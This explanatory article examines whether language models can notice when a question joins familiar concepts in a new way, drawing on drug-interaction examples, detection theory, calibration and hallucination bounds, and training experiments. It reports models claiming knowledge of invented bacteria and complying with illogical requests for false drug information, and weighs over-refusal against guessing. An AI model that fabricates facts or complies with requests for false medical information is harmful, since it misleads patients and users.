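# Can language models tell when a question combines familiar concepts in a way they have never learned?

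## What it means for a combination to be new to a model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text, its training data, to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many of the questions users ask them join concepts that the training data mention separately but never together. Such a pairing or sequence of concepts is a new combination. Models handle many new combinations without difficulty but give fluent, false answers about others. Researchers want to know whether a model can tell when a combination is new. In practice, they ask whether something measurable changes in the model's replies or in the calculations behind them, and whether developers can use that change to make the model hold back when it should.

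### Four questions about a medicine

Lansoprazole is a common drug that reduces stomach acid. The four questions below all mention it, and each calls for a different response.

| Question | Kind | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Is tarvolexin safe to take with lansoprazole? (No drug called tarvolexin exists.) | Unfamiliar topic | Replies that it has no information about a drug of that name |
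| Does lansoprazole interact with the antibiotic ceftriaxone? (Suppose the training data cover each drug but never the pair.) | Combination needing its own fact | Replies that it knows of no evidence on the pair and sends the user to a pharmacist or an interaction database |
| How many micrograms of lansoprazole make half a grain? | Derivable combination | Answers: about 32,400 |
| Which blood group does lansoprazole have? | Invalid combination | Rejects the premise, since drugs have no blood group |

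A topic is unfamiliar when the question contains a name or concept that the model has rarely or never encountered. Models differ widely even on these questions. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 invented names of bacterial species, and let them answer "NA" for names they did not recognise. About a third of all replies claimed some knowledge of a species that does not exist. The best model made this mistake for 0.5% of the names and the worst for 92%. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) describe a related weakness, in which models elaborate on invented details planted in medical prompts.

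Some of the bacterial names are hard to categorize. "Mycobacterium ferrum" joins a real genus to the Latin word for iron, so both parts may well have appeared in a model's training data. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). At that level, even "tarvolexin" is a new string of familiar pieces. Spelling alone can't distinguish an unfamiliar topic from a new combination, because the difference lies in the concepts.

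Some combinations need their own fact because the answer can't be worked out from the parts, as with the effect on the heart of taking ceftriaxone and lansoprazole together. *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* (Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier study of the QTc interval, an electrical measure of the heartbeat whose lengthening can precede dangerous rhythms. The interval was on average 12 milliseconds longer in men and 9 in women who took both drugs than in patients who took either alone. Other drugs of lansoprazole's class did not show this effect, so anyone reasoning by analogy from them would wrongly conclude that the pair is also free of it. In the paper's own study of 31,152 hospital patients on ceftriaxone, ventricular arrhythmia or cardiac arrest occurred in 3.4% of those who also took lansoprazole and 1.2% of those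 who took another drug of the class. The gap shrank to 1.7 percentage points after adjustment for differences between the groups. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the study was observational and the lansoprazole patients were sicker to begin with.

Some drug interactions can be predicted from facts about each drug. *Literature Based Drug Interaction Prediction with Clinical Assessment Using Electronic Medical Records* lists 13,197 potential interactions, based only on laboratory data about which enzymes break down each drug and which drugs block those enzymes. In patient records, five pairs raised the risk of muscle disease by more than the sum of the two drugs' separate risks. For two of the five, the laboratory data also predicted a strong interaction. A model that had learned the enzyme data could have derived those two, at least as hypotheses. The same applies to everyday phrases.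 *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes properties that a phrase inherits from its parts, properties that emerge only in the combination (an apple on a toothpick is unstable) and properties that the combination cancels (a peeled apple is no longer red). Someone who knows what peeling does can work out the last example. Whether a combination is derivable therefore depends on what else the model has learned, and some cases will be borderline.

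The question about half a grain is not one of them. A grain is an old pharmacy unit of about 64.8 milligrams, so half a grain is about 32.4 milligrams, or 32,400 micrograms. Probably hardly anyone has ever measured lansoprazole in grains, but a model that can do both conversions, one after the other, can answer the question.

An invalid combination joins real concepts in a way that has no sensible answer. A model may not object to one even when it knows the parts. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five models on illogical requests for false information, built from the brand and generic names of real drugs. The models could match those names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in 50 out of 50 cases. These models are now old, and compliance is weak evidence about whether a model detected the problem, because it may have some internal signal that a request is senseless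 and still comply.

### New, beyond the model's ability, and invalid

Whether a combination is new to a model depends on the model's training data. A question is beyond a model's ability if the model cannot answer it reliably, and researchers call the limit of what a model can reliably answer its knowledge boundary. A question's validity depends on the world, so an invalid question is invalid for every model.

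Any of these properties can occur without the others. The half-grain question is new but within a model's ability. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is senseless, but linguists have quoted it so often that it isn't new to any large model. A question can also be beyond a model's ability without being new. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five models 791,060 questions based on Arabic Wikipedia, eight times each in Arabic and in English. Depending on the model and language, between 67% and 93% of the questions were answered correctly in fewer than a quarter of the attempts. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so some of these facts may have been missing from it, but training data usually includes Wikipedia. A model may also answer a question about a new pair of drugs correctly by luck, since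 a guess at a yes-or-no question is often right.

"Unanswerable" can also mean either that a specific model does not know the answer or that no human does. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates these two cases. Before the first study of ceftriaxone and lansoprazole together, nobody knew about their interaction. Since then, it has been unknown only to people and models that have not encountered the result.

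Novelty alone is no reason for a model to refuse a question, because most of what people write is new. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, treat the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways as a core component of knowing a language. They compared fresh Wikipedia text with a training set of 103 million words and found that 6% of the word pairs and 31% of the three-word sequences in the fresh text were absent from the training set. New sequences are still common when the training set is much larger. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched a corpus of 334 billion tokens for sequences from human text written after the corpus was collected. About 5% of the two-token sequences and 98% of the ten-token sequences (roughly seven or eight English words) were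 absent. Even among search queries, which are short, Google says 15% each day are new.

Counts of this kind overstate the novelty of ideas, because a reworded sentence counts as new even when its content is old. Merrill and colleagues therefore suggest treating verbatim novelty as an upper bound. Even if the true figure were much lower, a model that refused every new combination would be nearly useless.

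### Probability, confidence and abstention

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. During training, as Millière explains, an algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error. To answer a question *q*, the model selects a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ is the product of the steps:

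P(*a* | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

Asked whether ceftriaxone and lansoprazole interact, a model might give a probability of 0.6 to "No" as its first token and 0.3 to "Yes". Unlike a database, which returns nothing when it has no entry for a pair, a language model always gives probabilities for the next token. The 0.6 might come from documents about this pair or from the general pattern that most drugs do not interact, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

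Confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers derive it from token probabilities or ask the model to state a number, and according to *I-CALM* (2026), comparisons of the two methods have found both agreement and gaps. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a confident answer can still be false, but a model's self-assessment can still be informative. In tests on real bacteria, Münch and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 72.6% for species on which the models rated their knowledge as limited to 79.7% for those on which they rated it as extensive.

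Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each, it is well calibrated when 80 answers are correct and overconfident by 20 percentage points when only 60 are. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about new combinations. For example, if it answers 78 of 90 questions about familiar pairs of drugs correctly, but only 2 of 10 about new pairs, the total is still 80. The model appears perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is right about new pairs only 20% of the time while stating 80% confidence.

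Abstention covers declining to answer, saying "I don't know" and rejecting a question's premise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models abstain too rarely because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The opposite mistake is over-refusal, which means abstaining from a question the model would have answered correctly, for example by declining to convert half a grain. Making a model more cautious usually reduces false answers but increases over-refusal, unless the model is cautious specifically on questions it would have answered wrongly.

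AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal picks out the right questions. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two new combinations scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each new combination with each familiar one gives six pairs. The new combination scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Someone still has to choose a threshold for flagging a combination as new. At 0.5, this detector would catch one of the two new combinations and wrongly flag one of the familiar ones.

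The scores can also come from the model's internal states instead of its reply. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises through a series of stages called layers. The list at a given position and layer is a hidden state, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from hidden states. Aijaz and colleagues trained probes on 5,000 questions for each of three models, half of them known to the model and half unknown, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. At the best layer, the probes separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for the larger Gemma-4-31B, while question length alone reached at most 0.58. The test was easier than real use because the unknown half contained only questions that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and the test left out facts that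 the model only partly knew.

Millière stresses that probing shows only correlation. A hidden state may contain information that has no effect on what the model writes. The Arabic study gives some reason to take this seriously, because Llama-3.1 hedged on 51.5% of the unknown questions in Arabic but only 5.0% of those in English, although the probe's training questions came equally from both languages.

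### Where the question comes from

Three lines of research are closely related to this question, but none by itself tests whether a model notices a new combination. The oldest concerns compositional generalization, which means giving correct answers to new combinations of parts learned in training. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack people's ability to build and understand new expressions systematically from known parts. Researchers later built artificial datasets to test this, as Millière recounts. One, SCAN (2018), pairs commands such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions and then tests models on longer commands. Early networks did badly on such datasets, and many later ones do well. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, would count a combination as new only if its overall effect is also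 new. They also point out that the training data of large models are mostly unknown, so outsiders testing a released model usually have to presume that a combination is new. All of this work scores models on accuracy, so a model could get full marks without showing any sign that it had noticed the combinations were new.

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that differ from a model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) groups it with anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open set recognition, and describes how models that handle both images and text have made the boundaries between these fields less clear. An unusual input may be easy, like the half grain of lansoprazole, and a detector of unusual text might not flag "ceftriaxone and lansoprazole" because the phrase would look ordinary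 in any hospital chart.

Knowledge-boundary research comes closest, since it studies whether a model's signals match the limits of what it can answer. It drew on a quadrant that sorts knowledge by whether a model has it and whether the model is aware of having it. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists uncertainty estimates, calibration and probes of internal states as the main ways to find the boundary. These methods usually don't show why a model fails. In the data of Aijaz and colleagues, for example, "unknown" covers any question that a model keeps getting wrong, whether it contains a name that was rare in the model's training data or a familiar name about which the model lacks just one fact.

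## What theory says about detecting new combinations

Theorists specify the training set, so they know which combinations are absent from it. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) give a definition close to what "new combination" means here. They study image generators trained on pictures of two coloured shapes, one partly covering the other. Four values describe each picture: the colour and shape of the back figure, and the colour and shape of the front one. A combination (*f*₁, …, *f*ₘ) is out-of-distribution if no training picture has exactly those values. It is *compositionally* out-of-distribution if, in addition, every value *f*ⱼ occurs in position *j* of some training picture.

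This definition depends on position. Suppose blue shapes appear only in front during training. A blue circle behind a red triangle is then not compositionally out-of-distribution, because the generator has no examples of blue at the back. If the training set does contain a red triangle behind a blue circle, the paper calls the reversed picture *positionally* out-of-distribution. Similarly, a text corpus might describe a drug only as raising the blood levels of other drugs, and never as the one whose level rises. Whether a combination counts as new also depends on which factors a researcher lists. If dose, age and diagnosis count as factors too, almost every medical question is new.

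### New sequences and new functions

The definition above is syntactic, since it compares lists of parts. Pruthi and colleagues argue for a functional one, under which a combination is truly unseen only if it maps inputs to outputs in a way that no training combination does. They work with sequences of simple functions. For example, "sort" puts the letters of a string in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter. Take a model trained on three of the six possible ordered pairs and tested on the other three:

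| In training | In the test | Do the outputs match? |
|---|---|---|
| sort, then filter | filter, then sort | Always: both give the vowels in alphabetical order |
| mode, then sort | sort, then mode | Always: both give the most frequent letter |
| filter, then mode | mode, then filter | Only for some strings |

For "banana", both sequences in the last row give "a". For "pepper", filtering first leaves "ee", whose mode is "e", while taking the mode first gives "p", which the filter deletes.

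Two compositions *F* and *F*′ are equivalent over a set of inputs *S* if *F*(*x*) = *F*′(*x*) for every *x* in *S*. The degree of shared equivalence is the proportion of test compositions that are equivalent to a training composition. For the test compositions in the table, this proportion is 2/3 if *S* contains all strings and 1 if *S* contains only strings whose most frequent letter is a vowel. At most one of the three test sequences is therefore functionally new, although all three are syntactically new.

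Pruthi and colleagues also measure how differently the training and test sets use each function. The position-wise coverage shift compares how often each function stands in each place of a sequence of length *k*:

*D*ₚₒₛ = (1/*k*) Σⱼ KL(*P*test(*T*ⱼ) ‖ *P*train(*T*ⱼ))

Here *T*ⱼ is the function in place *j*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), which is zero when two distributions match. Suppose half of the training sequences start with sort and a quarter each with filter and mode, while half of the test sequences start with mode and a quarter each with sort and filter. The divergence for the first place is ¼ log₂(½) + ¼ log₂(1) + ½ log₂(2) = 0.25 bits. The pairwise shift applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions. In the table, the position-wise shift is zero because each function comes first once and second once in both training and test, but the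 pairwise shift is infinite because no test pair occurs in training. The pairwise shift is infinite for any new sequence of two functions. For longer sequences, it distinguishes new arrangements of familiar neighbouring pairs from sequences containing pairs that never occur in training.

The functional definition sensibly excludes trivial novelty. If the training data include the question of whether lansoprazole interacts with ceftriaxone, reversing the order of the drug names changes the string but leaves the problem the same. However, checking whether two problems are equivalent requires their correct outputs. Pruthi and colleagues can run their functions on 1,000 random strings and compare the results, but a detector has no function it can run to get the correct answer for an unstudied pair of drugs.

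### How far substitution can reach

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows what a learner could infer from the training data alone by swapping fragments that behave alike. Suppose the data state that Anna's mother and Ben's wife were both born in Leeds, and that Ben's wife works for the railway. "Anna's mother" and "Ben's wife" give the same result in the one context they share. A learner that treats them as interchangeable would conclude that Anna's mother works for the railway too.

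That conclusion is rash, since many women were born in Leeds. The definition therefore includes a required strength of evidence, *k*. Two fragments are functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training data and give the same result in all of them. Two inputs are linked if they differ only by an exchange of equivalent fragments. The *k*-coverage of the training set is the set of all inputs connected to a training example by a chain of these links. The question about Anna's mother's employer is covered for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2.

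Coverage depends on the data and not on the model, so researchers can compute it before training, at least for short inputs of fixed length. Outside the coverage, substitution gives no basis for an answer. A model may still reach the correct answer in another way, for instance if it has learned that the order of two inputs doesn't matter.

Outside artificial tasks, an answer can be false even when the question falls inside the coverage. If a corpus showed lansoprazole and a related drug behaving alike in dozens of contexts, substitution would repeat the mistaken analogy described earlier, that lansoprazole is harmless with ceftriaxone because the related drug is. When a combination has to be learned as a separate fact, shared behaviour in other contexts is a poor guide to the answer.

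### Why familiar parts give no warning

The simplest detector would add up how familiar each part of a question is. Let *a*(*x*) be the familiarity of a colour and *b*(*y*) that of a shape, so that the score of a combination is *s*(*x*, *y*) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*y*). Suppose the training data contain red squares and blue circles, but no red circles or blue squares. Then

*s*(red, square) + *s*(blue, circle) = *a*(red) + *b*(square) + *a*(blue) + *b*(circle) = *s*(red, circle) + *s*(blue, square)

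If a combination's score is the sum of its concepts' familiarity values, and the model has seen red squares and blue circles but not red circles or blue squares, then the two seen combinations have the same total score as the two unseen ones, because each pair contains all four concepts once. For example, with familiarity values of 5 for red, 2 for blue, 4 for square and 1 for circle, the seen combinations score 9 and 3 and the unseen ones both score 6. Because the totals are equal, the two pairs have the same midpoint, so one pair's scores always lie between the other's or match them. The AUROC on these four items is therefore exactly 0.5, whatever the familiarity values.

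Multiplying the values instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps the ranking the same. The problem affects every rule under which a more familiar part never lowers the score. Such a rule can rank red square above red circle only if "square" is more familiar than "circle", but it can rank blue circle above blue square only if the opposite is true, so it cannot do both.

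Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, prove a general version for images and captions. They take two correct image–caption pairs, (*u*₁, *v*₁) and (*u*₂, *v*₂), swap the captions, and compute

Δ = *s*(*u*₁, *v*₁) + *s*(*u*₂, *v*₂) − *s*(*u*₁, *v*₂) − *s*(*u*₂, *v*₁)

This kind of comparison cancels every additive score if and only if each image and each caption has the same total weight on both sides. If the score also includes a term *c*(*u*, *v*) for the pairing itself, which a detector of new combinations needs, only that term remains in Δ.

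An unbalanced test can hide a detector's lack of information about pairings. If we add blue squares to the training data, only red circles are missing. Blue and square now each occur in two training combinations, and red and circle each occur in one. Adding these counts gives 3 for red square, 3 for blue circle, 4 for blue square and 2 for red circle. The additive detector now picks out the missing combination perfectly because its parts are rarer, even though the detector has no information about pairings. Zhou and Xiang produced the same effect with synthetic data. A detector that scored the parts separately had an AUROC of 0.50 when only the pairing differed, and 1.00 after they added a difference in the parts. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to new combinations, unless the familiar and new combinations in the test use the same parts.

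Some learning systems acquire a pairing term without being designed to. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyses kernel models, which make predictions from the similarity between a new input and each training example. It assumes that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. For inputs with two parts, the output on a training pair then has the form *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*y*) + *f*₁₂(*x*, *y*), where *f*₁₂ is the pairing term. On an unseen pair, the output is *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*y*). If asked about two drugs that never occurred together in training, such a model would add up what it had learned about each drug separately. This is reasonable for some derivable questions but works badly for questions about interactions. Kernel models approximate neural networks only under certain conditions, such as very wide layers.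 Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar behaviour in several image-recognition networks but did not test language models.

The lack of a learned term for a pair can signal that the combination is new. For example, a kernel model can be trained to output 1 for red square and for blue circle. If similarity is the number of shared parts, it is 2 for identical combinations, 1 for those with one part in common and 0 otherwise. Each training example then gets a weight of ½, and the output for red circle is ½ + ½ = 1, the same as for the training examples. If similarity is instead the square of that number (4, 1 or 0), each weight is ¼ and the output for red circle is only ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The second model responds to whole pairs as well as to parts, so its output is lower for the unseen pair.

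Representations that help a model generalize to new combinations may also make those combinations harder to detect. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that image models can transfer to all combinations, under a set of practical requirements, only if each concept adds its own vector to the representation, at right angles to the vectors of other concepts. If a language model's hidden state for a pair were such a sum, *u*(*x*) + *v*(*y*), a linear probe with weights *w* would compute the additive score *w*·*u*(*x*) + *w*·*v*(*y*) and fail on the four shapes. A more complex probe could identify both parts and look up the pair, but the record of past pairings would then be in the probe and not in the model. The hidden states of language models may not be purely additive, but a model could in principle generalize well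 to new combinations and have no linear trace of their novelty.

### Learning a detector from familiar examples alone

Training a flexible detector on a large sample of familiar inputs might avoid these problems. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this can work. The detector is trained only on in-distribution examples and must then flag inputs from a different distribution. Detection counts as learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training examples, comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair of distributions under consideration.

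Detection is unlearnable for every non-trivial class of detectors if familiar and new inputs can come from any two distributions. One reason is that the distributions may overlap, and no label is always right for an input that can come from both. Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable for a class of detectors with limited complexity (a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, as ordinary neural networks have) if there is no limit to the number of inputs they can accept as familiar.

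That result does not apply to questions of limited length, because there are finitely many of them. For finite sets in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in terms of AUROC if and only if the class of detectors contains a perfect ranking for every possible way of splitting them. The proof covers classes that can rank any single input last. Additive scores meet this condition but have no perfect ranking for the four shapes, so more training data would not fix an additive detector. A lookup table can produce every ranking required, but it flags any familiar input it has not yet stored. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, which no table could hold. However, 5,000 drugs form only about 12.5 million pairs, which a developer with access to the training text could index.

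Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, partly because they also consider a weaker standard, under which the number of examples required may vary from one problem to another. Even by this standard, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable when the inputs are continuous. If a share α of the test inputs is out-of-distribution, no method keeps its expected error below α(1 − α) (25% when α is one half) on every problem. Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a known minimum distance τ, because the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It is also learnable if the distributions are smooth enough.

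Methods based on distance have difficulty detecting new combinations. Suppose red square and blue circle are familiar but red circle is new. In an additive representation, let the two colours and the two shapes each be a distance *d* apart, with the colour difference perpendicular to the shape difference. Red circle then lies *d* from each familiar combination, while the familiar combinations lie √2 × *d* ≈ 1.4*d* from each other. A detector with a radius small enough to reject red circle would accept little more than rewordings of the combinations already in its sample.

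These theorems rule out a universal detector that learns only from familiar inputs and works against anything. They don't rule out a detector that targets one kind of combination, has access to the training text, or trains on examples of unseen pairs. They also concern the slightly different problem of detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. A new combination may come from the same source and be missing only because the sample was finite. For example, hospital records could easily have mentioned ceftriaxone and lansoprazole together in a document that the developer did not collect.

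### Missing facts and false statements

In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that the next item from a source is not in the sample already collected. The Good–Turing method estimates it as the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If 2,000 of 10,000 statements about drug pairs each report a fact that appears nowhere else in the sample, then about 20% of further statements from the same source should report facts that are not in the sample.

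Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connect this quantity to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability *z* have an average probability of about *z* in real text. In the example, a calibrated model puts roughly 20% of its probability on statements, true or false, that are missing from its training data. If nothing in the data indicates which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, almost all of that 20% falls on false statements. The model therefore hallucinates at about the rate of the missing mass, less a correction for any miscalibration.

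The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch. Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, because a model can work them out from rules, and they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about them. Their distinction roughly matches the one between combinations that need their own fact and combinations that a model can derive.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the analysis to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let *sr* be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number *N* of training examples. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

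error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With 100 million training examples, *sr* = 0.2 and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. For a yes-or-no question *E* is 1, so the formula subtracts 2 and gives no information. It therefore applies to a question such as "What dose adjustment does this pair require?" more readily than to "Do these two drugs interact?".

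None of this makes errors inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in their sense because it abstains where its training text would give an answer. A model can be badly calibrated in this sense and still state its confidence accurately. For example, it could abstain on most questions and be correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

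Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination if the model still produces new statements. Let *U* be the set of all statements absent from the training data. The model's innovation rate, *g*(*U*), is the total probability it gives to these statements, and the model *innovates* if *g*(*U*) > 0. An innovation need not be original or useful, so even a trivial rewording counts. A fact is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, and any other statement is a hallucination.

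The proof assumes that there are at most *K* facts, a tiny share of all possible statements, and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. The chance that any unseen statement is a fact is then at most *K*/|*U*|, where |*U*| is the number of unseen statements. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, that is 0.1%. So if a model gives any probability to an unseen statement, there is at least a 99.9% chance that it sometimes hallucinates. The paper also shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least *g*(*U*) × (1 − *K*/(δ|*U*|)), where δ is a chosen risk of failure and *g*(*U*) is the rate at which the model innovates. If the model in the example innovates 10% of the time and δ is 0.01, it hallucinates at least 9% of the time. Conversely, every hallucination is an innovation, since the training data contain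 only facts.

Das and Srivastava also tested the link on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the two rates tracked each other closely. This is weak evidence, because the judges decided only whether each output could pass as a review, and the paper leaves open whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

The bounds depend mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava note that this can be relaxed so that some unseen statements are up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one, which weakens the bounds. In the example, the guarantee disappears once *r* reaches 1,000. Knowledge that applies to new cases can easily create differences in likelihood that large. For example, two unit conversions are enough to show that "half a grain is about 32,400 micrograms" is true and to rule out every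 other number, whether or not the sentence occurs in the training data.

To say new things without ever erring, a model must therefore be able to tell some true unseen statements from false ones. It could do this by deriving them or by using outside feedback, which Das and Srivastava mention as a possible remedy. For an unstudied pair of drugs, it may be unable to do either, and then it has to abstain. A perfect detector of new pairings would not be enough to decide when to abstain, because it would flag the half-grain question as well as the drug question. The model also needs some indication of whether the parts determine the answer.

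## Experiments that control which combinations a model is trained on

Researchers who build the training data can leave out chosen combinations and be certain that the model has never been trained on them. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) describes a test in the SCAN dataset where the training data includes the command "jump" in very few combinations. A later dataset, COGS, covers a wider range of new combinations. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced a third dataset, CFQ, and found that accuracy depends closely on how far the combinations in the test differ from those in training. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each step.

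### New sequences of known functions

Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models, to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. Their "direct" models were trained on only the function names, the input string and the final output. In one dataset, the six functions were random letter substitutions, so no two sequences did the same thing. The direct models applied the training sequences almost perfectly, even to new strings. The researchers had left a fifth of the sequences out of training, and on those the direct models scored 0% at every length from two to six functions.

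With more ordinary functions, such as sort and filter, different sequences often give the same output. Accuracy on sequences of six such functions then depended on how many of the test sequences had an equivalent in training:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

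For this table, two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 random strings. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, accuracy was 84% even on the split that supposedly contained no equivalents, because many partial equivalents remained. A researcher who removed only near-exact duplicates would conclude that the models combine functions well. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) had earlier found that direct models had limited success on letter substitutions. Pruthi and colleagues think this success came from scoring training and test sequences together, and from padding that accidentally created equivalents.

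The effect also appeared when they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B (trained the existing model further on their own data). To test real programs, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of code from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They picked nine problems with six solutions each and added four solutions per problem to the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy on the solutions they had kept back rose substantially as they included more problems, but was barely better than the original model's when they included none. The pattern was the same when they replaced the function names with random strings. Llama3's original training data may have contained some of these programs, so the novelty here is only presumed.

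### Two facts that never meet in training

Models that recall two facts separately can fail when a question joins them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. GPT-2 models trained on these biographies recalled 97% of the single facts. They answered correctly only about 1% of the time when asked for the birthday of someone's friend, and larger versions, up to 774 million parameters, did no better.

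The researchers then divided the people into two groups and added statements that combine two facts, but only about people in one group, the exposed group. They tried nine ways of writing the added text. With the best one, the model correctly answered 76% of the two-step questions about exposed people whom the researchers had left out of fine-tuning. For the unexposed group, accuracy stayed at 1–2% under all nine. Some of the additions also made the model forget single facts about the unexposed group, but forgetting cannot fully explain the low accuracy. In one run with a Llama-style network, the model recalled 99% of the single facts about unexposed people and still answered only 1% of the two-step questions correctly. The success on the exposed group is weaker evidence that the model can combine facts, because the training text had already combined facts about these same people. The model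 failed on three-step questions for both groups.

Not every new pair of facts fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts of the form "Anna's mother is Ruth" and "Ruth works for the railway". The training data contained every single fact, but the researchers built the two-step training questions from only some of them. They then tested pairs that had never occurred together:

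| Did training use the first fact in two-step questions? | Did training use the second fact in them? | Accuracy on the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect, after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear gains late in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

By the fifth layer, the model has usually identified Ruth as Anna's mother. The remaining layers must then look up Ruth's employer from a hidden state rather than from the written name "Ruth". But when the model learns the single fact about Ruth's employer, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers learn only to pass it on. The upper layers learn to do the lookup only for facts that served as the second step of a training question. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the upper and lower layers share their parameters and running the text through them twice. With the same parameters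 handling both steps, the model generalized to all four kinds of pair.

All four rows contain new combinations of familiar facts, so novelty alone does not predict the failures. A detector would also have to account for how the model had previously used the second fact.

Larger models also fail to combine two facts when both are invented. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the spouses and birthplaces of fictional characters. The researchers included two-step questions about 450 couples in the fine-tuning data, then tested the models on the same kind of question about 243 other couples. All four models knew the single facts, but when they had to answer the two-step questions immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

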